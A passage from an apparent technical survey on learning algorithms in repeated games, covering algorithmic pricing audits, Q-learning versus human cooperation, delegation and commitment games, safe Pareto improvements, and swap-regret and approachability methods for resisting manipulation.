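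In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, sellers using Q-learning settled on high prices and still passed the audit when the regulator allowed a wide range of costs, because their prices looked competitive for a seller with higher costs. In such cases, the regulator has to investigate what costs are reasonable in that market.

The test also can't distinguish a seller that leads its rivals towards high prices from one that charges too much out of ignorance. Hartline accepts this, since neither is behaving competitively, and leaves open whether the first is colluding. The test also needs a lot of data. Halving the regret the regulator will tolerate roughly quadruples the number of rounds required.

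### Algorithms and people in the prisoner's dilemma

In practice, algorithms cooperate less readily than these results might suggest. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning algorithms with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 25 if both defected and R if both cooperated, where R was 32, 40 or 48. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. The discount factor δ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. For the human players, δ was the probability that the game continued after each round.

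The algorithms in the main comparison remembered only the previous round. For each of its four possible outcomes, they estimated the long-run payoff of each action. They updated these estimates using the payoff they had just received plus δ times the best estimate for the situation that followed. Unlike regret, these estimates can therefore reflect how the opponent reacts. Each pair trained until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, up to a maximum of a billion rounds in total. The researchers then measured cooperation over 1,000 further rounds and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each setting. For the human results, they recruited 240 participants for the four settings with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9, and took the remaining results from earlier experiments.

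With the standard amount of exploration, the algorithms never cooperated more than 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas people reached about 90 per cent in some settings. The table shows how many percentage points more often people cooperated, first compared with the standard algorithms and then with algorithms that explored much more during training:

| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
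| **0.5** | 8; 8 | 21; 21 | 42; 45 |
| **0.75** | 19; 19 | 59; 60 | 37; 41 |
| **0.9** | 27; 36 | 41; 60 | 23; 7 |
| **0.95** | 14; 44 | 27; −2 | 28; −4 |

People cooperated more than the standard algorithms in all twelve settings, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Algorithms that explored more cooperated slightly more than people in the two settings most favourable to cooperation, but in several others the exploration made them cooperate even less than the standard ones.

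When cooperation was attractive, people mostly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The algorithms often learned two rules that people hardly ever used. Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates if both players chose the same action in the previous round. Win-shift-lose-shift cooperates only if both defected, so two players who follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

These rules would make very different commitments. The table shows how a patient optimizer would respond to each of them if it knew the rule:

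| Learner's rule | Optimizer's best plan | Optimizer's average | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | Always cooperate | R | R |
| Win-stay-lose-shift, R = 40 or 48 | Always cooperate | R | R |
| Win-stay-lose-shift, R = 32 | Always defect | 37.5 | 18.5 |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | Always defect | 37.5 | 18.5 |

The rules that people preferred would secure cooperation from a patient optimizer at all three values of R. Win-shift-lose-shift would never do so, though it was the most common rule among the standard algorithms at R = 48 and δ of at least 0.9. (Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay-lose-shift as an equilibrium at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, but a player who defects once there gets 50 and then 25, instead of 32 twice.)

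The experiment didn't test committed menus. The algorithms adapted to each other during training, and neither faced an opponent that knew its rule and planned against it. The human players didn't announce their strategies either. The pairing also affected what the algorithms learned. When the researchers rematched algorithms within larger groups, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the most common cooperative rule. To test a committed menu, researchers would have to publish a rule such as tit-for-tat, bind one player to it, and see how opponents who know the rule respond.

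## Limiting the policies a learner may choose from

Committing to one algorithm fixes everything a learner will do. Its designer may prefer to leave some choices open, because the learner will get information during play that the designer doesn't yet have. For example, the retailer from the first section could approve three price schedules and let its pricing program pick one after observing demand. A policy set like this uses the learner's information, but the learner may also choose in ways the designer dislikes.

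### Delegation

Economists study this trade-off through the delegation problem, which Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977. The simplest version has no opponent. The designer wants a decision to match a state θ, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The designer's loss is the squared distance between the decision and θ. Only the learner observes θ, and its ideal decision is θ + 0.2. The designer cannot pay the learner to behave differently, so it can only fix the set of permitted decisions.

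With full freedom, the learner always decides 0.2 too high, and the loss is 0.040. If the designer permits only one decision, the best choice is 0.5, with an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. A cap is better than either. Suppose the learner wants θ + b and may choose any decision from 0 to c. It then chooses θ + b if this is below the cap, and otherwise chooses c. The expected loss is

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3,

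which is smallest at c = 1 − b. For b = 0.2, the best interval is therefore [0, 0.8], with an expected loss of about 0.029. The learner chooses the cap whenever θ is above 0.6, and 0.8 is the best decision for someone who knows only that θ is between 0.6 and 1.

| Disagreement b | Best interval | Expected loss with this interval | With full freedom | With one fixed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
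| 0.05 | [0, 0.95] | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | [0, 0.8] | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | [0, 0.6] | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | [0, 0.5] | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The designer can justify allowing a wider set of policies when its aims are closer to the learner's, because it risks less from the learner's choices and can gain just as much from the learner's knowledge. At a disagreement of 0.5, the learner always chooses the cap, so its knowledge is of no use to the designer.

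Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that an interval is the best set when the two sides' aims are sufficiently aligned. Otherwise, leaving a gap in the set can help. Suppose the learner is too cautious and prefers the decision 1/2 + (θ − 1/2)/5, which is always between 0.4 and 0.6. If the learner may choose any decision, the expected loss is 0.053, and no interval lowers it, because an interval can only make the learner respond less to θ. If the designer permits only 1/4 and 3/4, the learner chooses 3/4 whenever θ is above 1/2, and the loss falls to 0.021.

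### Discarding actions in a game

In a game, the opponent also reacts to the restriction. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) studies games in which both players first discard some of their strategies and then play with the rest, each knowing what the other has kept.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that has kept D will use it, since defecting pays more against either action. Only whether each player has kept D therefore matters (the optimizer's payoff comes first):

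| | Learner discards D | Learner keeps D |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimizer discards D** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Optimizer keeps D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Choosing whether to discard D (defect) is itself a prisoner's dilemma. A learner that discards D just makes itself easy to exploit, and even if both players would like to discard it, each does better by keeping it.

Discarding D works if the optimizer wants to follow the learner's example. Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, gives a game that differs from the prisoner's dilemma in just this way:

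| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimizer cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Optimizer defects** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The learner still gains by defecting, whatever the optimizer does, but this optimizer prefers to match the learner's action. Without commitment, both players therefore defect and get 1. If the learner rules out defecting in advance, the optimizer cooperates and both get 2.

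In a repeated game, the players can discard whole strategies instead of single actions. Renou shows that this can lead to efficient outcomes even in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. A learner that keeps only grim trigger, for example, can still punish a defection. Over 100 rounds, the optimizer's best reply is to cooperate 99 times and defect only in the last round.

When the actions are numbers, such as prices or tax rates, a player can discard part of the range. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) apply this to tax treaties in *Bilateral Commitment*. In an invented example, two countries set tax rates t and t′ in per cent. The first country's tax base is 120 − 2t + t′, because a higher rate drives some of the base abroad. The second country's base follows the same formula with the rates swapped.

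| | First country's rate | Second country's rate | First country's revenue | Second country's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 40 | 40 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| First country rules out rates below 42.9 | 42.9 | 40.7 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Best equal rates | 60 | 60 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

The minimum rate helps both countries because the second country responds by raising its own rate. But the countries cannot reach 60 this way, because if one of them ruled out lower rates, the other would do better to charge 45 and collect 40.5. Bade and colleagues prove that outcomes reached by discarding actions are almost always inefficient in games like this one, and that discarding in several steps doesn't help.

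In other games, it can matter whether players discard actions in steps. Ishii constructs a game with five actions for each player in which both get 1 without commitment. If they discard actions only once, without randomizing, they can reach at most 2 each. With four rounds of discarding, they can reach 9 and 10. The player who gets 9 could get 10 with an action it has already discarded, and the other player makes its last concession only after seeing that action discarded.

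A designer can also limit which sets a player may commit to. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) show that if a leader must pick one of several intervals that divide up its range of actions, its payoff lies between its payoffs with no commitment and with full commitment. If the first country's law offered only two tax bands, below 45 and from 45 up, the country would choose the upper band and collect about 32.06.

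### Commitments that depend on each other

Discarding D fails in the prisoner's dilemma because it is unconditional. The learner would like to give up D only if the optimizer does the same. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows how such conditional commitments can work even in a one-round game.

In their example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and otherwise defects. Each spouse can also act without a lawyer, in which case the other side's lawyer cannot tell in advance what the spouse will do. With the payoffs from the running example, a spouse gets:

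| Own choice | Against a flexible lawyer | Against a tough lawyer | Against a spouse who cooperates alone | Against a spouse who defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate alone** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect alone** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and if both spouses do so, they cooperate.

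The flexible lawyer avoids a circularity by responding to the other side's choice of lawyer, not to the other lawyer's action. If both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to mismatching, no outcome fits. Similarly, two shops cannot both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. They can commit to conditional advertisements only if each advertisement names a definite price for every advertisement the other shop might run.

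Kalai and colleagues prove that in any finite two-player game, the right set of commitment devices lets the players reach every CSP that gives each player at least its threat value, while leaving them free to play without committing. In the proof, each player submits a contract (the CSP it wants), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the contracts differ, both players play their fallbacks. If the contracts are identical, the players add their numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw a pair of actions with the probabilities in the contract.

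The numbers replace a coin toss that both sides trust. In one of the paper's games, each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. The players can average 5 each if they agree that the first player alone fights when the fractional part of the sum of their numbers is below 0.5, and the second player alone fights otherwise. If they submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, its fractional part is 0.3, and the first player fights. As long as one player draws its number uniformly, the other can't influence the odds. If a player submits a different contract, the opponent fights, and the player who deviated gets at most 2.

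Kalai and colleagues compare this with Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model of program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing a mixed strategy. Tennenholtz considers equilibria in which the players don't randomize over programs, so their actions are independent draws. In the game above, such programs can give both players at most 3 1/8 each, which they get when each fights with probability 5/8.

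The theorem determines which outcomes are possible, but not which one the players will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, the possible outcomes include mutual cooperation, mutual defection and the one-sided deal giving one player 13/3 and the other 1. Kalai and colleagues expect that players would have to talk first to agree on a contract. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information, who can also make what they reveal depend on the other's commitment. Kalai and colleagues leave open what happens when devices only restrict the players to subsets of their strategies.

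### Safe Pareto improvements

A policy set of this kind can help even if nobody can predict what will happen within it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study such cases in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil reserves. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army, and each leaves the decision to a representative. If both demand it with armies, they go to war. Here are invented payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

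| | Both have armies | Neither has an army |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −6, −6 | 2, 2 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Both refrain** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If only one country has an army, it gets 6 and the other gets −6. A country therefore always does better by having an army and refraining than by choosing either option without an army, so by default both countries arm. The parliaments don't know what their representatives will then do. The countries may go to war, or one may give way.

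Suppose the countries simply agree to disarm. Each representative then does better by demanding, whatever the other does, so both demand and each country gets 2. This avoids a war, but it isn't safe for both countries, because disarming reduces Aliceland's payoff from 4 to 2 if Bobbesia would have given way in the armed game.

A safe agreement also changes the representatives' goals. Each parliament tells its representative to consider only the unarmed options, and to act as if a clash of demands were worth −6 instead of 2. The representatives now face a choice with the same payoffs as in the armed game. If they would have gone to war, both now make unarmed demands, and each country gets 2 instead of −6. In every other case, both countries get what they would have gotten without the agreement.

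This argument relies on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never use an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't affect how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a representative who knows that war is no longer possible may be bolder. If both sides then demand the desert when Bobbesia would otherwise have given way, Aliceland is worse off. The representatives must also be unable to ignore their instructions, since a country that secretly raises an army can invade. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore looks for safe improvements based on promises that others can verify after the game.

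Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding safe improvements is NP-complete under some assumptions about play, so it may be impractical in large games. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a more direct construction for players who submit programs. Each player adds a renegotiation step to its usual program. If both programs have this step and their usual actions would lead to an inefficient outcome, the programs instead play an outcome that is better for both players.

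The same reasoning can help an outsider choose a game for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken, in which each wants the other to give way, or give them $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken. But for some other choices of games, the outsider can identify one that is better for both players without predicting how they would play.

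### From a policy set to a menu

A policy set together with a rule for choosing from it is a learning algorithm, so it has a menu. In each round, the rule uses the history to select a policy, and that policy uses the history to select a mixed strategy. The policy set alone doesn't have a menu, because the optimizer also needs to know how the learner will choose from it.

Suppose the designer permits only "always defect" and tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against the ordinary optimizer, different rules lead to different results:

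| Rule for choosing within the set | Optimizer's choice from the menu | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Use tit-for-tat throughout | (C, C) | 3 |
| Use tit-for-tat if the optimizer opens by cooperating, otherwise always defect | (C, C) | 3 |
| Defect in odd rounds, use tit-for-tat in even rounds | ½(C, D) + ½(D, C) | 2.5 |
| Run multiplicative weights over the two policies, holding the optimizer's moves fixed | (D, D) | 1 |
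| Always defect | (D, D) | 1 |

Multiplicative weights makes the learner defect because tit-for-tat falls behind by 1 or 2 whenever it cooperates, and the comparison ignores the optimizer's reaction.

Without knowing the rule, the designer can still say which outcomes are impossible. Both policies cooperate in a round only if the optimizer cooperated in the round before (apart from tit-for-tat's opening move). Over a long game, the learner therefore cooperates at most as often as the optimizer does, so

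φ(D, C) ≤ φ(C, D).

The CSPs that satisfy this inequality form a set with the corners (C, C), (C, D), (D, D) and ½(C, D) + ½(D, C). This is the menu of extended tit-for-tat from an earlier section, and the menu of every rule in the table lies inside it. The learner gets at least 1 everywhere in this set, and an optimizer with ordinary payoffs never gets more than the learner. A designer can therefore guarantee both properties without knowing the learner's rule.

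Limiting a learner to a set of policies guarantees nothing if it can combine them into any algorithm. For example, a learner that may switch every round between "always cooperate" and "always defect" can use any sequence of actions. To restrict such a learner, the designer must also limit when it may switch.

Removing a policy rules out some outcomes, but it can also add outcomes to the actual menu. If the learner runs multiplicative weights over the two policies, its menu is the segment from (C, D) to (D, D). Removing "always defect" changes the menu to the tit-for-tat triangle, which contains (C, C) but not (C, D). The learner's payoff then rises from 1 to 3 against the ordinary optimizer, but falls from 5 to 3 against the earlier optimizer that adds half the learner's payoff to its own.

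A restriction can also hurt the learner by shrinking the menu. Under the table's second rule, the optimizer's opening move determines the policy. If the designer removes tit-for-tat, perhaps because it sometimes cooperates with a player that is about to defect, the menu shrinks to the segment and the learner's payoff falls from 3 to 1. The same change would be harmless if the learner was going to defect anyway. A designer therefore can't judge a restriction by the removed policy alone.

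### Comparing policies instead of actions

A learner can choose better within a policy set if it accounts for how the opponent reacts to each policy. A 2004 algorithm by Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo is based on this idea. The learner follows one policy for many rounds in a row and rates it by what it actually earned in those rounds.

Suppose the learner chooses between "always cooperate" and "always defect", and its opponent plays tit-for-tat. If the learner tests each policy for one round at a time, defecting always looks better. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the learner has just cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if it has just defected. If the learner tests each policy for 100 rounds at a time, cooperating looks better. A block of cooperation after a block of defection earns 0 + 99 × 3 = 297, while a block of defection after a block of cooperation earns only 5 + 99 × 1 = 104.

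Testing how an opponent responds can permanently lower the learner's payoff. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, point out that no learner can get the best possible payoff against both grim trigger and a player who always cooperates. The learner has to defect at least once to tell them apart, and grim trigger then never cooperates again. They suggest considering only opponents who respond just to the learner's recent actions, or who always play every action with some positive probability. Alternatively, the learner can aim for the best average payoff still possible after its early mistakes.

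The Manipulator algorithm first tries to reach an outcome that is good for both players by rewarding and punishing its opponent. If the opponent seems to follow a rule that depends only on the last k rounds or fewer, Manipulator learns that rule and plays a nearly best response. If its average payoff drops too low, it switches to a strategy that guarantees its security value. In simulations with 200,000 rounds per game, it had the best average in almost every type of game, but did less well in strongly adversarial games such as rock-paper-scissors. The learning phase needed for its guarantee grows exponentially with k.

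In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called repeated policy regret. It compares what the learner earned with what another strategy would have earned if the opponent had reacted to that strategy. Earlier research on policy regret in games also allowed the opponent to react, but compared the learner's play only with single actions.

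If two players use tit-for-tat, each has an ordinary regret of 2 per round. Under repeated policy regret, only a defection in the last round would have helped, because the opponent would have punished an earlier one. The total regret is therefore 2, and the average per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. But two players who always defect also have no repeated policy regret, so the measure allows cooperation but doesn't require it.

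A learner cannot always achieve low repeated policy regret. Liu and colleagues prove that the comparison strategies must not change too quickly, and that both they and the opponents must have imperfect memories. Otherwise, an early mistake could affect the rest of the game, as it does against grim trigger.

Even under these conditions, repeated policy regret is hard to minimize, because the learner's strategies in different rounds multiply each other's effects. Liu and colleagues therefore also study a simpler measure that changes the learner's strategy in only one round at a time. For two players, their guarantee for this measure holds only if the opponent's probability of taking any action after one history is at least 7/8 of its probability after any other. An opponent that cooperates 53 per cent of the time after the learner cooperates and 47 per cent of the time after it defects meets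 this condition, but tit-for-tat falls far short. Another of their algorithms works against a version of tit-for-tat that makes occasional random errors, as long as the opponent changes its rule slowly.

They tested the simpler measure in a stag hunt, where two players get 1 each if both hunt stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.8. In 10,000 runs from random starting points, learners that minimized the measure tended towards both hunting stag. This is an easier test than the prisoner's dilemma, because neither player gains by switching to hare when both are hunting stag.

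### When both players choose

If both players commit to policies at the same time, neither can count on the other to adapt. Suppose each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma must choose between "always defect" and tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players average 3 each per round, and every other pairing averages 1 each in the long run. Tit-for-tat is therefore never the worse choice.

A larger policy set can make the players worse off. Suppose each player may also make the one-sided offer from an earlier section, which is to cooperate in a third of the rounds if the opponent cooperates in all of them. A player who expects the other to accept this offer will make it and get a payoff of 13/3. But if both make it, each soon breaks the other's terms, and both defect for the rest of the game. The players can avoid this by agreeing in advance to exclude such offers.

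Many users of learning algorithms can choose the goals they give the algorithm but not the algorithm itself. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) models this as a game between the users. Each user reports its payoffs to its agent, the agents play a repeated game using the reported payoffs, and the users receive their true payoffs. The game is manipulation-free if no user can gain by lying when all the others are honest.

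Lying pays in a game that Powers and Shoham use for another purpose. Call the users Ann and Ben, with Ann's payoff first:

| | Ben's agent plays Left | Ben's agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's agent plays Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Ann's agent plays Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

If both users are honest and their agents have no regret, Ann's agent learns to play Down, Ben's agent responds with Left, and Ann gets 2. But suppose Ann tells her agent that each payoff from Up is 2 higher than it really is. Her agent then learns to play Up, Ben's agent responds with Right, and Ann gets 3. Ben also gets more, 2 instead of 1.

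In the prisoner's dilemma, a user gains nothing by reporting false payoffs to their own agent. An honest opponent's agent defects whatever the other agent does, so a user whose false report leads their agent to cooperate only lowers their own payoff. False payoffs can change which action a no-regret agent favours, but they can't make it reward cooperation and punish defection. That requires an agent that can follow a policy like tit-for-tat.

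## Richer games and several learners

No-swap-regret algorithms protect a learner from manipulation when two players each choose from a list of actions. Many strategic situations are more complicated. A bidder may know something its opponent doesn't, a poker player makes several decisions in a row, and the owner of an online marketplace deals with many sellers at once, each of them learning.

### A buyer with private information

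In a Bayesian game, a player has private information and can base its action on that information. Suppose that in every round a buyer, the learner, wants either an apple or a pear with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. Whichever fruit it wants is worth 2 to it. The seller, the optimizer, sets a single price for all fruit, 1 or 3, and the buyer must order before seeing the price. Buying therefore earns the buyer 1 if the price is low and costs it 1 if the price is high.

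The buyer has four plans: always buy, buy only when it wants an apple, buy only when it wants a pear, or never buy. If it randomizes among them, its expected payoff depends only on the probability y_A that it buys when it wants an apple and the probability y_P that it buys when it wants a pear. Its possible strategies (y_A, y_P) form a square with the four plans at the corners.

In an extensive-form game, players make decisions in sequence. Suppose the buyer first decides whether to enter the shop, then sees the price and decides whether to buy. The probability of a purchase at the low price is the probability of entering times the probability of buying once inside, so payoffs are no longer linear in these probabilities. Game theorists restore linearity by using the probabilities of whole sequences of moves. Let e be the probability that the buyer enters, b₁ the probability that it enters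 and would buy at the low price, and b₃ the probability that it enters and would buy at the high price. The buyer's strategies are then all points (e, b₁, b₃) with b₁ and b₃ between 0 and e, and e at most 1.

Both examples are polytope games. In these games, the optimizer picks a point x from one polytope (a bounded convex set with flat sides and finitely many corners), and the learner picks a point y from another. Each player's payoff is linear in x when y is fixed, and linear in y when x is fixed. A matrix game is the special case in which the corners are the players' actions and the other points are mixed strategies. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* extends the theory of menus to all polytope games. A CSP is still the average of x ⊗ y, and a closed convex set is a valid menu exactly when, for every x, it contains x ⊗ y for some y.

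### One average, several histories

Swap regret is harder to carry over. Suppose the fruit seller charges the low price in half of the rounds, and the buyer then follows the plan "buy either". In the other half the price is high, and the buyer alternates between "apples only" and "pears only". The CSP contains the following shares of all rounds:

| | All rounds at this price | Rounds in which the buyer would buy an apple | Rounds in which it would buy a pear |
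|---|---|---|---|
| **Low price** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **High price** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The buyer earns 1 in each low-price round and loses 1/2 on average in each high-price round, so it averages 1/4. If it had bought nothing whenever it followed one of the single-fruit plans, it would have averaged 1/2. Its average swap regret over the four plans is therefore 1/4.

But a different history leads to the same CSP. The buyer could have alternated between "buy either" and "buy neither" in the high-price rounds. It would then have followed "buy either" in three quarters of all rounds, two thirds of them at the low price, and "buy neither" only at the high price. Replacing either plan with another would not have helped the buyer, so its swap regret would have been 0.

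The two histories differ only in what the buyer would have done if it had wanted the other fruit. This difference never affects either player's expected payoff, because the buyer wants only one fruit per round. A strategy such as (1/2, 1/2) has the same ambiguity within a single round, because it can be an even mixture of "apples only" and "pears only" or of "buy either" and "buy neither".

One solution is to treat every plan as a separate action and require the learner to specify how often it uses each. This gives full swap regret, also called normal-form swap regret. It prevents manipulation, but the number of plans grows very quickly. With 20 kinds of fruit and a two-way decision for each, there are 1,048,576 plans, though 20 probabilities are enough to determine all payoffs. Blum and Mansour's construction would run a separate no-regret algorithm for each plan.

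Other methods avoid this dependence on the number of plans, but the number of rounds they need to bring average full swap regret below ε may be exponential in 1/ε. Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2024 that this exponential dependence is unavoidable in extensive-form games.

### Profile swap regret

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* instead defines a measure that depends only on the CSP. Let

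r(x, y) = max over y′ of u_L(x, y′) − u_L(x, y)

be what the learner loses by playing y against x instead of a best response. Now split the CSP into parts,

φ = Σₖ λₖ (xₖ ⊗ yₖ),

where the weights λₖ are positive and add up to 1. The average profile swap regret of φ is the smallest value of Σₖ λₖ r(xₖ, yₖ) over all such splits. Both fruit histories have a profile swap regret of 0, because their common CSP can be split as in the second history, where each plan is a best response to the prices it meets.

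In a matrix game, profile swap regret is zero exactly when ordinary swap regret is zero. In any polytope game, the CSPs with zero profile swap regret form the convex hull of all x ⊗ y where y is a best response to x. This follows from the definition, because a split has no regret only if every part has this form.

The paper then proves that an algorithm is non-manipulable if and only if its average profile swap regret goes to zero against every opponent. One direction works as it does for matrix games, because no corner of the hull gives the optimizer more than its Stackelberg value. For the converse, suppose the menu contains a point φ outside the hull. Some plane then separates φ from the hull. If the optimizer's payoff increases in the direction from the hull towards φ, then φ gives it more than any point in the hull does, and therefore more than its Stackelberg value.

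In the corresponding proof for matrix games, Mansour and colleagues gave the optimizer a new and much larger set of actions. The separating-plane proof changes only the optimizer's payoffs, so the learner's game stays the same.

A variation of the fruit game shows how the seller can profit. The seller now stocks both fruits when it charges the low price but only one when it charges the high price, so it has three actions. Stocked fruit costs it nothing, and a fruit it has to fetch costs 6. The buyer's payoffs do not change. Suppose that in the first history the seller stocks apples whenever the buyer follows "apples only" and pears whenever the buyer follows "pears only".

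The CSP now lists these rounds separately, with one unrandomized plan against each of the seller's actions. No other split is possible, so the profile swap regret is 1/4. The seller earns 1 in each low-price round and 3 in half of the high-price rounds, for an average of 1.25, which is above its Stackelberg value of 1. It can get the Stackelberg value by always charging the low price, or by charging the low price half the time and otherwise stocking apples at the high price, which leaves the buyer indifferent and willing to buy only apples.

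The new menu shares two other properties with M_NSR. All no-profile-swap-regret algorithms have this same menu, and every no-regret menu contains it, as long as the optimizer can make each of the learner's plans the only best response. The menu is also Pareto-optimal under this condition. The fruit game does not meet this condition because "apples only" is a best response only when the buyer is indifferent among all the plans.

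### Distance instead of regret

A learner can bound the optimizer's gain more directly by keeping the CSP close to this menu. If the two are at most D apart and the optimizer's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the optimizer gets at most D√(d_L d_O) more than its Stackelberg value. Here d_L and d_O are the numbers of coordinates in the learner's and optimizer's strategies, which in matrix games are their numbers of actions.

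This bound doesn't depend on the size of the learner's payoffs, unlike the bound from swap regret. In Hartline's two-by-two example, where the learner had only 0.01 at stake, the usual regret bound guaranteed that the optimizer's average gain would be below 0.1 only after about 2.8 million rounds. In the version of the theorem that the paper uses, Blackwell's algorithm keeps the average distance at or below 2/√T, so the optimizer's gain is at most 4/√T, which is below 0.1 after 1,600 rounds.

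### Weaker and stronger measures

Linear swap regret covers only changes to the learner's strategy that are linear maps, possibly with a constant added. In the fruit game, the buyer could replace its decision about apples with "always", "never", its decision about pears, the opposite of either decision, or a mixture of these. None of these changes would help in the first history. Always buying or never buying would bring an average of 0, and exchanging the two decisions would leave the average at 1/4. Linear swap regret is therefore 0, even when the seller can exploit the buyer by choosing what to stock.

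Polytope swap regret, which Mansour and colleagues introduced in 2022, splits the learner's strategy into plans separately in each round and chooses the splits that make regret smallest. It can't combine rounds the way profile swap regret does. Each measure in the table is at least as large as the one above it, and the numbers are for the first history:

| Measure | One high-price action | Two high-price actions | Prevents manipulation | Efficient algorithm known |
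|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear swap regret** | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| **Profile swap regret** | 0 | 1/4 | Yes | Yes |
| **Polytope swap regret** | 1/4 | 1/4 | Yes | No |
| **Full swap regret** | 1/4 | 1/4 | Yes | No |

If the buyer tossed a coin between the two single-fruit plans in every high-price round instead of alternating, polytope swap regret would also be 0 in the first column, but full swap regret would remain 1/4.

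The two columns also show that profile swap regret depends on which actions the optimizer has, even when the learner's payoffs are identical. A learner that observes only its own possible payoffs in each round can't determine which column applies. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* proves that such a learner must have vanishing polytope swap regret to be protected in every game with the same set of learner strategies.

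### An algorithm that avoids the hard test

Blackwell's algorithm has to find the point of the target set nearest to the current average. For the no-profile-swap-regret menu, even calculating the distance to this point is NP-hard in Bayesian games, because the optimizer's best payoff on the menu is its Stackelberg value. Mansour and colleagues showed that this value is hard to compute even approximately.

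The learner can still approach the menu efficiently. It uses a method called semi-separation, adapted from work by Daskalakis and colleagues on linear swap regret:

1. The learner starts with a simple collection of candidate halfspaces that includes all the relevant halfspaces containing the menu, along with others that don't contain it.
2. It picks a candidate θ · φ ≤ c, based on play so far, and looks for a strategy y that satisfies θ · (x ⊗ y) ≤ c for every x.
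3. If such a strategy exists, the learner plays it. It doesn't matter whether the halfspace really contains the menu.
4. If no such strategy exists, some x defeats every y, including a best response to x. The candidate therefore excludes a point of the menu. The learner discards all candidates that exclude this point and picks another.

The learner thus never has to check whether a halfspace contains the whole menu. It finds out that a candidate is wrong only when the candidate would prevent it from choosing a move. The average distance from the menu still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the computation in each round is polynomial in T and the numbers of coordinates. But the learner may have to refine its collection several times in a round using the ellipsoid method, a general search procedure that is often slow in practice.

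### A faster algorithm

Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, replace this search with a method that Bernstein and Shimkin published in 2015. The learner keeps a running total Δ of the differences between the tables x ⊗ y from actual play and a sequence of points on the menu. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner solves a zero-sum game in which it tries to minimize Δ · (x ⊗ y) and an imaginary opponent tries to maximize it. This gives a strategy y for the learner and a strategy x* for the imaginary opponent.
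2. The learner plays y. It also computes a best response b to x*, so that x* ⊗ b is a point on the menu.
3. When the real optimizer has played x, the learner adds x ⊗ y − x* ⊗ b to Δ.

Let v be the value of the zero-sum game. The learner's strategy guarantees Δ · (x ⊗ y) ≤ v whatever the optimizer plays, and the imaginary opponent's strategy guarantees Δ · (x* ⊗ b) ≥ v, so the inner product of Δ with the new difference is at most zero. The squared length of Δ therefore grows by at most a constant per round, and the average distance from the menu is at most 2B/√T, where B is the largest possible length of a table. *Profile Swap Regret, Manipulability, and Response-Based Approachability*, a tutorial chapter, gives the full proof.

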